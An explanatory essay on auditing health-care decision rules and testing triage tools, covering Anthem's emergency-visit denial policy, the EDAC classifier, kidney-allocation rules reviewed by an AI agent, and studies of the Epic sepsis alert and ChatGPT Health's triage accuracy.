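In 2017 the insurer Anthem began reviewing emergency visits in some US states, and could refuse to pay for them, if the final diagnosis was on its list of non-emergency conditions. According to *Analysis of a Commercial Insurance Policy to Deny Coverage* (Chou, Gondi and colleagues, 2018), Anthem exempted children under 15, people who came by ambulance or at the weekend, and people who had a CT or MRI scan, intravenous treatment or a hospital admission. It also exempted travellers and anyone more than 15 miles from an urgent care centre.

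The EDAC, a Canadian rule that Strum and colleagues helped to develop, has a different purpose, which is to classify past visits for research and planning. A visit is "avoidable" if the patient was aged 18 to 70, had one of the two least urgent triage levels, saw no specialist, received a main treatment from a set list and went home afterwards. If the triage level was one step more urgent but the other criteria are met, the visit is "potentially avoidable". All other visits are "not avoidable".

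An auditor can start by writing down when each fact becomes available.

| Fact | Rule that uses it | When someone first knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Both | Before the visit |
| Day of arrival, use of an ambulance | Anthem | When the patient sets out |
| Triage level | EDAC | Soon after arrival |
| Scan or intravenous treatment | Anthem | During the visit |
| Specialist consultation, main treatment | EDAC | During the visit |
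| Final diagnosis | Anthem | At the end |
| Admission or discharge | Both | At the end |

Someone deciding at home whether to go to hospital knows only the information in the first two rows and her own symptoms, and neither rule uses symptoms. This limits how the EDAC can be used, and Strum and colleagues say it isn't suited to decisions at the time of care. It is a more serious fault in Anthem's policy, under which a patient may have to pay for the visit because she didn't know her diagnosis in advance.

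The exemptions also have flaws. Anthem presumably exempted weekends because most doctors' offices are closed then, but they are also closed on weekday nights. When Chou and colleagues tested the policy on past visits, half of those it flagged had begun between 5 pm and 8 am on weekdays. Under the exemption for scans, if two patients arrive with the same pain and leave with the same listed diagnosis, but only one had a scan, only that patient is exempt. A hospital could therefore protect its patients' coverage by scanning more of them.

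Contradictions are easiest to find when the rule is short. The EDAC sorts patients into three age bands (under 18, 18 to 70, over 70) and five triage levels, and asks three yes-or-no questions. That makes 3 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 120 combinations. A short program can list them all and confirm that each falls into exactly one class, with two avoidable, one potentially avoidable and 117 not avoidable. The list also shows that a 71-year-old with a mild sore throat always counts as "not avoidable". This may be sensible caution, but it puts some minor complaints in that class.

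A rule can also contradict a higher authority. In the chest CT case described earlier, anyone could have found the conflict by comparing the insurer's criteria with Medicare's rule. For emergency visits in the United States, the higher authority is the "prudent layperson" standard, which most health plans have to follow. Under this standard, a visit qualifies as an emergency if a person with average knowledge of health and medicine could reasonably expect serious harm without immediate care. The decision depends on the symptoms, including severe pain, rather than the final diagnosis.

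A list of final diagnoses therefore isn't enough to determine whether a plan has to pay. Anthem used its list to pick visits for review, so the list alone doesn't prove that Anthem broke the standard. That depends on whether its reviewers considered the symptoms the patient had on arrival.

### Replaying a rule on past visits

Chou and colleagues applied Anthem's policy to a national survey of emergency visits from 2011 to 2015. The survey included 28,304 visits by privately insured people aged 15 to 64, which represent 29.6 million visits a year. Anthem's 2018 list for Indiana matched 35.5% of these visits. After the exemptions, 15.7% of all visits remained open to review and possible refusal, or 4.6 million a year if every commercial insurer had adopted the policy. This estimate is probably a little high because the survey did not record every exemption.

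Replay also lets an auditor compare two versions of a rule before either affects anyone. Anthem's 2017 list for Missouri matched 46.6% of the same visits before exemptions were applied, 11 percentage points more than the Indiana list.

The researchers then checked how many of the flagged visits had involved emergency-level care. They counted a visit if a nurse had triaged it as urgent or emergent, if the patient had two or more diagnostic tests, or if the patient was admitted or transferred. Of the flagged visits, 39.7% met this definition, or about 1.8 million a year.

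The patients' symptoms are a harder test for the policy, because the threat of refusal can discourage unnecessary visits only if people can tell in advance which visits are unnecessary. The table shows some common symptoms among all visits that shared a symptom with a flagged visit.

| Main symptom | Flagged by the policy | Admitted or transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Sore throat | 47.0% | 6 of 419 visits in the survey |
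| Back pain | 29.0% | 3.3% |
| Headache | 7.7% | 5.0% |
| Abdominal pain | 4.3% | 15.9% |
| Chest pain | 3.9% | 26.5% |

People with a sore throat rarely needed a hospital bed, so a rule aimed at them would at least target the right group. People with chest pain, however, were nearly seven times as likely to be admitted or transferred as to be flagged by the policy. The chest pain patients it flagged had made the same reasonable decision to seek care as the others, but turned out not to be seriously ill.

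The symptoms behind the flagged visits also accounted for 87.9% of all visits in the study, and patients received emergency-level care in 65.1% of those visits. The 87.9% depends somewhat on the method. A symptom counted as shared if it appeared in at least two flagged visits within the same group of diagnoses, so a larger survey would find more shared symptoms. When the researchers required five visits, the figure fell to 74.7%.

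Emergency-level care is a proxy for a real emergency. A clinic could have done some of the tests, and doctors may order more of them because the patient is already in a hospital. But the count may also have missed some urgent visits, because the survey had no triage level for 30% of the flagged visits. Replay can show that a rule flags many people whom hospitals treated as emergencies, but not how many of them had a real emergency.

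Giannouchos and colleagues asked the same question about the NYU algorithm, using 27,068 adult visits from 2018 and 2019 that represent 190.7 million visits. They gave each reason for visiting the average rating of all the diagnoses it led to. For example, if six of ten people with stomach pain receive a diagnosis rated 100% nonemergent and the other four receive one rated 100% in need of emergency care, stomach pain is rated 60% nonemergent for all ten. The next table shows how many visits the algorithm could place in one category with high probability.

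| Visits placed in one category | By discharge diagnosis | By reason for visit |
|---|---|---|
| Any category, 100% probability | 38.5% | 0.4% |
| Any category, 75% probability | 53.9% | 12.4% |
| Nonemergent, 75% probability | 7.8% | 0.1% |

Most of the 12.4% were injuries and mental health or substance use problems, which the algorithm labels without rating their urgency. The bottom row, which matters most for a rule about avoidable visits, shows that almost nobody could be classed as nonemergent with 75% probability on arrival, based on the reason for the visit. Headache is 77.9% nonemergent as a diagnosis but 45.6% as a reason for the visit.

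Some of this drop comes from the method itself, since averaging over many diagnoses nearly always produces less certain ratings. A category also has to reach 75% by itself, so a complaint rated 40% nonemergent and 40% treatable in primary care counts as uncertain, even though a clinic could probably have dealt with it. Patients also know more than the few words a nurse writes down, such as how bad the pain is and whether they have had it before. The true share of visits that someone could recognise as minor on arrival is surely above 0.1%, but it would have to be far higher for the final diagnosis to be a fair test of a patient's decision to come in.

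The average visit was 21.8% likely to be nonemergent when rated by diagnosis and 21.6% when rated by reason for the visit. This close agreement is expected because one set of ratings is an average of the other, but it illustrates why a rule can be good enough for counting nonemergent visits and still be unfit for judging any single visit.

### What physicians found in 160 charts

Strum and colleagues tested the EDAC on visits to a hospital in Hamilton, Canada, in 2019. They drew 160 visits at random, split almost evenly among the three classes. Ten emergency physicians read the charts, two to each chart, without knowing the rule or the visit's class. They judged whether a primary care clinic that handles urgent but less serious problems could have managed the visit safely. The researchers had described the staff, imaging and laboratory tests at such clinics so that all the physicians would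 have the same kind of clinic in mind.

| EDAC class | Charts | Both said a clinic could manage it | They disagreed | Both said it needed the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | 54 | 52 | 1 | 1 |
| Potentially avoidable | 53 | 37 | 13 | 3 |
| Not avoidable | 53 | 13 | 7 | 33 |

(The paper's text swaps the 13 and the 3 in the middle row, but its own agreement figures only fit this version.)

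Physicians nearly always agree when the EDAC classifies a visit as avoidable. But both physicians thought a clinic could have managed 24.5% of the visits it classifies as "not avoidable" (bottom row). The age limit probably explains some of these, since the rule puts everyone over 70 in this class, and 33 of the 53 patients in it were over 60.

To find how many avoidable visits the rule misses, an auditor has to correct for the even split, because real visits don't divide equally among the classes. Suppose the rule classifies 20% of an emergency department's visits as avoidable, 30% as potentially avoidable and 50% as not avoidable.

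| EDAC class | Visits (invented) | Share both physicians would call avoidable | Avoidable visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | 200 | 96.3% | 193 |
| Potentially avoidable | 300 | 69.8% | 209 |
| Not avoidable | 500 | 24.5% | 123 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 525 |

The "avoidable" class contains 193 of the 525 visits that physicians would call avoidable, or 37%. Counting each physician's opinion separately gives 33%. So a planner who used this class alone would miss about two-thirds of the visits that clinics could take over. Adding the "potentially avoidable" class raises the share to 77%, but also adds many visits on which physicians disagree.

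These results depend on how visits are split among the three classes. If the split were 40%, 30% and 30%, the rule's "avoidable" class would contain 58% of the avoidable visits. The bottom row's rate also comes from a small sample, 13 of 53 charts, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 15% and 38%. That uncertainty alone could put the 37% figure anywhere from 33% to 40%.

Readers could easily miss this weakness because the paper reports a sensitivity of 68.9%, and sensitivity normally means the share of truly avoidable visits that a rule finds. In this paper, it means the share of ratings in the "not avoidable" class that agreed with the rule. The reported specificity of 97.2% is the share of ratings in the "avoidable" class that agreed with the rule. Both figures are useful, but neither gives the share of avoidable visits that the rule would find in an ordinary emergency department.

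If the EDAC is used to track avoidable visits from year to year, missing many of them may be acceptable as long as it misses a similar share each year. Using it to refuse payment would require much stronger evidence. Both physicians thought that one of the 54 visits it classified as "avoidable" needed the emergency department, and with a sample that small, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 10%.

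The physicians also read each chart knowing how the visit had ended, so they weren't applying the prudent layperson standard. To apply it, an auditor could show reviewers only the arrival notes, record their judgment, and then show them the rest. A visit that a clinic could have managed may still have been unavoidable for a patient who had no family doctor or found the clinic closed. Strum and colleagues acknowledge that the EDAC can't take such barriers into account.

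### Rules and case-by-case standards

The Hamilton physicians applied a standard rather than a rule. The question "Could a clinic have managed this safely?" leaves reviewers to decide which facts matter, as do the terms "medically necessary" and "prudent layperson". Before the study, the researchers decided to treat the physicians' judgments as a reliable benchmark only if Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was at least 0.6. Kappa was 0.69 across all 160 charts but 0.25 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.48) for the potentially avoidable visits.

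Kappa is low here partly because it corrects for chance agreement. Most ratings in that class favoured the clinic, so two physicians would often have agreed by chance. They agreed on 75.5% of the charts, but their disagreement on the other quarter makes the benchmark unreliable, so an auditor can't say with much confidence that the rule is wrong for these visits.

Applying a rule means ignoring whatever its writers left out, but any mistake in the rule recurs consistently, so an auditor who finds it once can count everyone it affected. Under a standard, a reviewer can consider that the patient lives alone or has had a heart attack before. Mistakes then vary with the reviewer, and an auditor can find them only by reading cases.

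Medicare expects decisions on medical necessity to reflect the individual patient's circumstances, so a Medicare Advantage plan has to apply a standard somewhere in its denials of care, even though a rule is easier to check. In the Hamilton results, physicians agreed well on the clear cases and poorly on the middle ones, which suggests that a payer could let a rule approve the clear cases and leave the rest to clinicians. An auditor would then check the rule by replaying it and reading a small sample of charts, and spend most of the reading time on the middle cases. This division only works if the clinicians use their discretion, and Cigna's doctors had little time to do so when they spent 1.2 seconds per refusal.

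### Checking 113 rules in place of 21,574 kidneys

People wrote the EDAC and Anthem's policy, but software can also learn rules from past decisions, and there may be too many of these for anyone to test each one as carefully as the EDAC was tested. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) tried having a language model check such rules one by one.

In the United States, nearly 30% of the kidneys that surgeons recover from deceased donors are never transplanted, although many patients are waiting. Coordinators offer each kidney to patients in ranked order, and the organ deteriorates while they work down the list. If a kidney seems hard to place, they can offer it out of sequence, but that means passing over patients with higher priority. The researchers wanted software to identify the kidneys for which this was justified.

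The researchers trained models to predict whether a patient among the first 100 on the list would accept a kidney. This prediction is a proxy for how hard the kidney is to place, not a medical measure. If the chance of early acceptance is *p*, keeping the kidney in sequence has an expected harm of 1 − *p*, because there is a risk that nobody will take it in time. Moving it out of sequence has an expected harm of β × *p*, where β is the harm of bypassing the list unnecessarily relative to the harm of risking a usable kidney. The two are equal when *p* = 1/(1 + β). The researchers set β at 0.5, so the software should keep a kidney in sequence when its chance of early acceptance is at least two-thirds.

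The models learned rules from data on 100,674 kidneys. Each rule describes a group of kidneys, for instance by the donor's age and blood tests. The researchers used a separate set of 21,573 kidneys to calculate a 99% Wilson interval for each group, which gives a plausible range for its early acceptance rate. They certified a rule for keeping kidneys in sequence if the whole interval was above two-thirds, and for moving them if it was entirely below. A rule whose interval included two-thirds led to no recommendation.

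The table shows four abridged examples. The quality score runs from 0% to 100%, and lower scores mean better kidneys. Creatinine is a substance whose level in the blood rises when the kidneys work poorly.

| Kidneys covered by the rule | 99% interval for early acceptance | Certified action | Audit's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 41.5–60.5%, creatinine up to 1.675 | 68.2–76.4% | Keep in sequence | Keep the rule |
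| The same, but creatinine 1.675–2.595 | 37.7–64.5% | Move out of sequence | Question the rule |
| Score above 90.5%, little scarring of the filters | 5.2–60.0% | Move out of sequence | Keep the rule |
| Score up to 41.5%, creatinine up to 2.595, some fibrosis | 48.6–71.0% | None | Not audited |

The rules came from two models, a single decision tree and a simplified version of a larger set of trees. The software acted when both models recommended the same action, or when only one made a recommendation. It reached a decision for 20,181 of the 21,574 kidneys in a final test set. The other 1,393 would have gone to a person, so the audit of the rules did not cover them.

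Certification shows only what surgeons and patients usually did with such kidneys in the past. Like the past approvals described earlier, those decisions may have been wrong, so Pollack and colleagues added a second check. An AI agent based on GPT-6 compared the 113 certified rules with published medical research and recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to physicians and reconsidering 8.

All eight questioned rules moved kidneys out of sequence. Six did so largely because of high creatinine, which can come from a temporary injury to the donor's kidneys. The agent cited recent studies in which transplants from such donors did not necessarily fail sooner. If those findings hold, surgeons may have been turning down good kidneys out of habit, and software trained on their decisions would keep treating these kidneys as hard to place.

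This evidence has a selective labels problem, however, because the studies followed kidneys that surgeons had chosen to transplant, which were probably the better ones. Reversing a rule could also backfire if surgeons still decline the kidneys. In the validation data, one of the eight rules covered 57 kidneys, and the interval for their early acceptance rate was 7% to 32%. If similar kidneys were kept in sequence, most would be offered to 100 patients without being accepted, however healthy they are.

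Pollack and colleagues call the audit exploratory. They did not specify in advance which topics to search, which studies to include or how to weigh the evidence. The agent chose its own 20 sources and criteria, and its instructions encouraged it to be permissive about keeping or reversing rules. It wrote specific reasons for the eight questioned rules and some of the referred ones, then assigned most of the others by type. The researchers leave clinical validation to future work, so nobody yet knows how many of the 62 retained rules a transplant surgeon would reject.

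The approach is still a promising way to direct clinicians' attention. If physicians accepted all the agent's recommendations, 2,710 of the 20,181 decisions would go to a person and the rest could remain automatic. The agent would also send a larger share to a person where the statistics were weaker, with 32.4% of kidneys sent when only one model had made a recommendation, compared with 10.0% when both had agreed.

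A rule that is correct on average can still be wrong for many of the cases it covers. Under the first rule in the table, between a quarter and a third of the kidneys kept in sequence would still not be accepted early. When a decision rested on the decision tree alone, the software's choice matched what later happened only 56.5% of the time. By checking rules one at a time, an auditor can find the groups that the software treats badly on average, but not the exceptions within a group.

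An auditor could check denial software in the same way if its decisions actually come from rules that someone can list. The auditor would compare each rule with the coverage criteria, starting with the rules that refuse the most care, and have clinicians read charts for the doubtful rules and for a random sample of the rest. A company may have to give up some accuracy to use such rules. By the researchers' measure, the readable rules made decisions that were 9.1% more costly on average than those of their best model, which nobody can read this way. A language model that reads the whole record and gives an answer may have no list of rules to check, so the auditor would have to go back to sampling cases.

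### A sound rule, badly applied

On 12 November 2026, UnitedHealth Group published an outside review of how UnitedHealthcare writes medical policies, the rules its staff use to decide whether to cover care. The company had hired two firms, FTI Consulting and Rubrum Advising, to compare the process with standards from bodies such as CMS and the National Academy of Medicine. According to Discoveries in Health Policy's *United Health Care Undergoes Audit of its Medical Policy Development Process* (2026), the firms also examined nine policies, on subjects from sleep apnea to heart monitoring, and found that all nine met their criteria.

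The reviewers called the process strong and evidence-based. Singh, in *UnitedHealthcare Policy Assessment Urges Clearer Provider Guidance*, reports that more than 80 staff work on the policies, that new writers get 18 months of mentoring, and that committees reconsider every policy at least once a year. The reviewers did not check whether the company's literature searches were complete, and they left out policies on drugs and behavioural health. They also looked at only nine policies. Even if they had drawn these at random, nine passes would be compatible with up to 30% of all policies failing.

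More importantly, nobody looked at individual decisions. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*, points out that how staff apply the policies matters to more than 48 million people in the company's plans. The reviewers did find that some policies were so long and dense that doctors and patients had trouble using them. The company's own staff may have the same trouble, which is a reason to expect mistakes. Suppose a policy covers patients who need therapy "daily" and its writers meant five days a week. A staff member who takes it to mean seven will refuse patients who qualify, and checking the evidence behind the policy would not reveal the error.

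UnitedHealthcare can catch some of these errors by tracking appeals and reversed decisions. Its policy team gets a monthly report on them and looks for signs that a policy is badly worded, that reviewers misread it or that the medical evidence has changed. The outside reviewers singled this out as a strength, and it is a sensible use of data the company already has. But patients and doctors appealed only about a tenth of its Medicare Advantage denials in 2025, so a misreading that mostly affects people who don't appeal could continue for years.

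The company's December 2025 review came closer to actual practice because it drew on audits by outside bodies. According to *UnitedHealth releases companywide policy audit report* in Becker's, 42% of the audits of utilization review had no negative findings.

An auditor who has already had clinicians read a sample of denials can tell bad rules from misapplied ones with little extra work. For each wrong denial, a clinician takes the relevant facts from the chart and someone applies the written policy to them again. If the care now qualifies, the rule was sound and the company misapplied it, perhaps by entering a wrong fact or misreading a term. If the care still doesn't qualify even though Medicare covers it, the rule is wrong. Suppose clinicians find 26 wrong denials among 200, and in 18 of them the care qualifies under the policy once the facts are correct. Changing the policy's criteria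 could then prevent at most the other 8. Preventing the 18 would require better training, clearer wording or repairs to the software that reads the records.

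## How are triage tools tested for missed emergencies?

A patient can appeal an insurer's refusal, but a patient whom a triage tool wrongly rates as low-risk may not learn of the mistake until she gets much worse. Testers therefore have to look specifically for missed emergencies. Emergencies are a small share of the patients a tool sees, so it can miss many of them and still have high overall accuracy.

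Suppose 1,000 people come to an emergency department, 50 of them with an emergency, and a tool rates each one.

| | Rated urgent | Rated non-urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency (50 patients) | 30 correct | 20 undertriaged |
| No emergency (950 patients) | 40 overtriaged | 910 correct |

The tool is right about 940 of the 1,000 patients, so its accuracy is 94%. A tool that rated everyone non-urgent would be 95% accurate and miss all 50 emergencies. The undertriage rate, the share of true emergencies rated too low, is 20 out of 50, or 40%. A vendor could also truthfully claim that 98% of the patients rated non-urgent could wait (910 of 930), but that figure is high mainly because emergencies are rare.

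A more cautious tool might miss only 5 emergencies but overtriage 150 patients, which would lower its accuracy to 84.5%. With 15 fewer misses and 110 more false alarms, it would still be the better tool if a missed emergency does more than about seven times as much harm as a false alarm.

With real patients, too, tools that agree with physicians about equally often can differ in safety. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* tested several older tools on data from 37 emergency patients. The symptom checker Ada agreed with physicians on 62% of patients and ChatGPT 3.5 on 59%, but Ada's advice was unsafe for 5 patients and ChatGPT's for 15.

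Testers can't find missed emergencies by looking for answers the model was unsure about. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots undertriaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time.

### Replaying past patients

Testers can run a triage tool on old records and compare its ratings with what later happened to thousands of patients. But the records also include what staff thought and did, so a model can appear to predict an illness by using the doctors' response to it.

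The best-known case is an alert for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. Epic, which sells electronic health record software, released the alert in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The tool regularly recalculates each patient's risk score and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis alert, meaning they tested it independently of the developer on patients the developer had not used. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the alert missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. It also went off during 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. Epic had reported better results, partly because it labeled sepsis cases differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*,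 one of the researchers objects that the company defined sepsis by billing codes alone.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) then tested whether the alert identified sepsis that doctors didn't already suspect. They used 77,582 stays at the same medical centre and varied only which predictions they counted. The table includes the AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it (guessing gives 0.5).

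| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the alert was no better than picking patients at random, since 4.9% of all patients had sepsis.

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or fluids. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already acted. Testers usually counted the model's scores until the patient met the criteria, and that cutoff was therefore too late.

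Clinicians' suspicion explains only part of the drop, because a model also has less data earlier in a stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So more than half of the drop might have happened anyway, but even then the alert was almost no use before doctors acted. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and published on its benefits for patients. Such benefits are possible, since an alert can speed up care for a patient whose doctor already suspects a problem, but they wouldn't show that the alert finds patients whom doctors have missed.

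When replaying past cases through a triage tool, an auditor should include only what staff had recorded by the time the nurse assigned a level. A replay can't show what would have happened to a patient under different care, which is another example of the selective labels problem.

### Changing one detail

Testers can also give a tool the same patient twice with one detail changed. If that detail should not affect urgency but the rating changes, at least one of the ratings is wrong. Testers can detect this error without knowing the correct rating.

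Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 220 real visits from a public sample of a Boston hospital's records. The model received each patient's age, sex, race, main complaint and vital signs, and chose a level on the Emergency Severity Index. Zhang then added a sentence about one of 32 other topics, such as insurance, housing or how the patient arrived. Each sentence had a favourable and an unfavourable version.

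The average rating differed significantly between the two versions for three quarters of the 32 topics, whereas chance alone would produce about two such differences. Some topics moved the rating in the same direction in both versions, which suggests that the model's rating depended on the mention of the topic rather than on what was stated about it.

How much this would matter to patients is hard to tell, because Zhang shows the sizes of the shifts only in charts, and a statistically significant shift can be tiny. If a sentence moved only 11 of the 220 patients by one level, all in the same direction, the average shift would be 0.05 of a level and still be significant.

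Many of the sentences also changed more than one thing. The unfavourable insurance sentence describes an uninsured patient who delays care because of the cost. A patient who delays care may well be sicker when she arrives, so a more urgent rating could be reasonable. The transport sentences compare a patient who noticed symptoms promptly and came by car with one who came by ambulance after a delay.

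Zhang found that the model treats arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity. In the hospital's records, White patients came by ambulance more often than Black patients with equally urgent conditions, so the model could move White patients up the queue. But ambulance arrival does give some information about severity, and the triage tool in the three emergency departments described earlier uses it too. A cleaner test would change only "by car" to "by ambulance".

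Even a well-run test of this kind shows only whether a tool's ratings are stable, so a tool that rated every patient non-urgent would pass.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later and published the results in Nature Medicine as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They used cases with known answers and varied the details.

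Researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. Three physicians independently set the correct level of urgency for each. The researchers then varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble with insurance, transport or work. Each of the 60 descriptions had 16 variants, which produced 960 responses. Half of the descriptions had a single correct answer.

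| Correct advice | Responses | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

The chatbot undertriaged 33 of the 64 emergencies, or 51.6%. All 33 times, it advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

Those 64 responses came from only two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, none of the chatbot's 128 responses missed the emergency. Combining the two sets would give an undertriage rate of 17%, so the result depends heavily on which emergencies the testers choose. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give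 you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the chatbot had trouble with cases that had an "element of time". In the asthma case, for example, it identified an early sign of failing breathing but dismissed it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

Among borderline cases, adding a comment from a friend or relative raised the share of responses that shifted to another level from 3.3% to 13.3%. Trouble with insurance or transport had no significant effect, and neither did race. But the data were compatible with an undertriage rate anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher for Black patients than for White patients, so the test couldn't rule out an important difference.

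The clearest effect came from adding normal laboratory results, which should have made no difference. When a patient described suicidal thoughts, a banner offering a crisis line appeared in all 16 variants, but it appeared in none when the same patient also reported normal results.

OpenAI told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, the company said it designed the tool for conversations in which users can ask follow-up questions and add context. The test told the chatbot to answer with a single letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask for more information.

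### Does the answer format matter?

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues examined this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). They gave one version of each of the 60 descriptions to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not to ChatGPT Health. They also rewrote the descriptions as a patient might phrase them, without adding or removing facts. The table covers the four descriptions behind the 51.6% figure.

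| Wording of the description | Form of the answer | Emergencies undertriaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, under the original test's rules | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's own style | Single letter | 21% |

For ketoacidosis, the models' free-text replies typically told the patient to check her blood sugar and ketones, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she couldn't take them. Two language models acting as judges had to turn each reply into one of the four letters, and they usually scored this advice as "within 24–48 hours". Every free-text miss was of this kind, so the models did not simply give worse advice when they answered in free text.

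The format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment on a different description of asthma, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers.

OpenAI's objection is partly right, since the undertriage rate depends a lot on how testers ask questions and score answers. But this doesn't show that the chatbot is safe. Nobody in either study tested the follow-up conversation, and a frightened patient may stop reading after the first reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose tests with scripted patient answers, so that a model can ask its questions before testers score its advice.

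Physicians disagree about whether the asthma case had to be rated an emergency. The six models usually rated it below an emergency in every format when the description gave only symptoms. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care for the cases the chatbot missed, but the physician who checked the later study's scoring did not accept that the asthma case had to be an emergency. That is one physician's view against three, and the disagreement matters because asthma accounted for most of the original misses.

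Newer models still miss some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing problems. The undertriage rate for high-risk cases was 8% (4 of 50) for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% (8 of 50) for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% (11 of 50) for Grok 4.1. Across all 150 responses per model, the rates were 4.7%, 9.3% and 13.3%, so even an undertriage rate can look better if testers include patients who were in little danger.

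### Monitoring a tool in use

Live monitoring follows real patients while staff or the public use the tool. Testers can see whether nurses ignore it, whether patients differ from those in the test, and whether its performance changes over time. A missed emergency is hard to detect if the patient never comes back.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians found fewer missed warning signs in answers from GPT-5.5 Instant than in those from older models or from other physicians. OpenAI also monitors live health conversations, and says that the share of responses with a flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. This monitoring is seriously limited as a test for missed emergencies, because advice to wait until tomorrow can be dangerous without containing a factual error, and the conversation may not reveal what happened to the patient.

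Hospitals can link a tool's ratings to later records, as researchers did with the second version of Epic's sepsis alert. Epic released this version in 2022 with a new type of model that each hospital can tune on its own patients. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the model's developers trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis, and its inputs still include the medicines a patient receives.

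*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The updated model therefore seems to rely much less on doctors' suspicions than the original did, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

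The new version can still miss many patients. The researchers compared hospitals at the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, where only 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the study left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. If they count as missed, the alert caught about 42% of cases there instead of 60%.

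Live use also affects the outcomes researchers count. In this study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so a patient missed by both the software and the doctors would not count as a miss. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, and the patient then counts as a sepsis case that the software correctly flagged. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests this effect was small. A hospital could look for overlooked patients by having clinicians read a random sample of charts from people the software never flagged.

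### Passing on only the most likely diagnosis

The judges in the chatbot study lost information when they reduced a conditional plan to one letter. Software can lose information in the same way when it passes only the most likely diagnosis to the next system.

*Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) works through an invented patient with chest discomfort. Her doctor asks the insurer to pay for a CT scan of her blood vessels, and the insurer covers it if her risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days is at least 2%. The next table multiplies the probability of each possible cause of her discomfort by its danger.

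| Possible cause | Probability | Risk if this is the cause | Contribution to her risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | 52% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Muscle or joint pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Blocked heart artery | 18% | 15% | 2.70% |
| Blood clot in the lung | 8% | 10% | 0.80% |
| Torn aorta | 4% | 50% | 2.00% |
| Total | 100% | | 5.57% |

Reflux is the most likely cause, but her risk is 5.57%, nearly three times the insurer's threshold. If the request lists only the code for reflux, the insurer's software uses the 0.1% risk for patients who really have reflux and denies the scan.

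Sending only part of the list may not help. If the insurer receives only the two harmless causes, which have a combined probability of 70%, and its software rescales them to total 100%, the calculated risk is again 0.1%. If the doctor listed only the three serious causes, the same method would give about 18%. Either side could therefore get the answer it wanted by choosing which diagnoses to include.

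Humpherys and Jones recommend reporting the missing probability. If the insurer knows that unlisted causes account for 30% of the probability and carry risks between 10% and 50%, her total risk must be between 3.1% and 15.1%. The insurer can then approve the scan without seeing the full list. Under a rule that requires a serious cause to be more likely than not, the insurer would still refuse the scan, because the probabilities of the three serious causes add up to only 30%.

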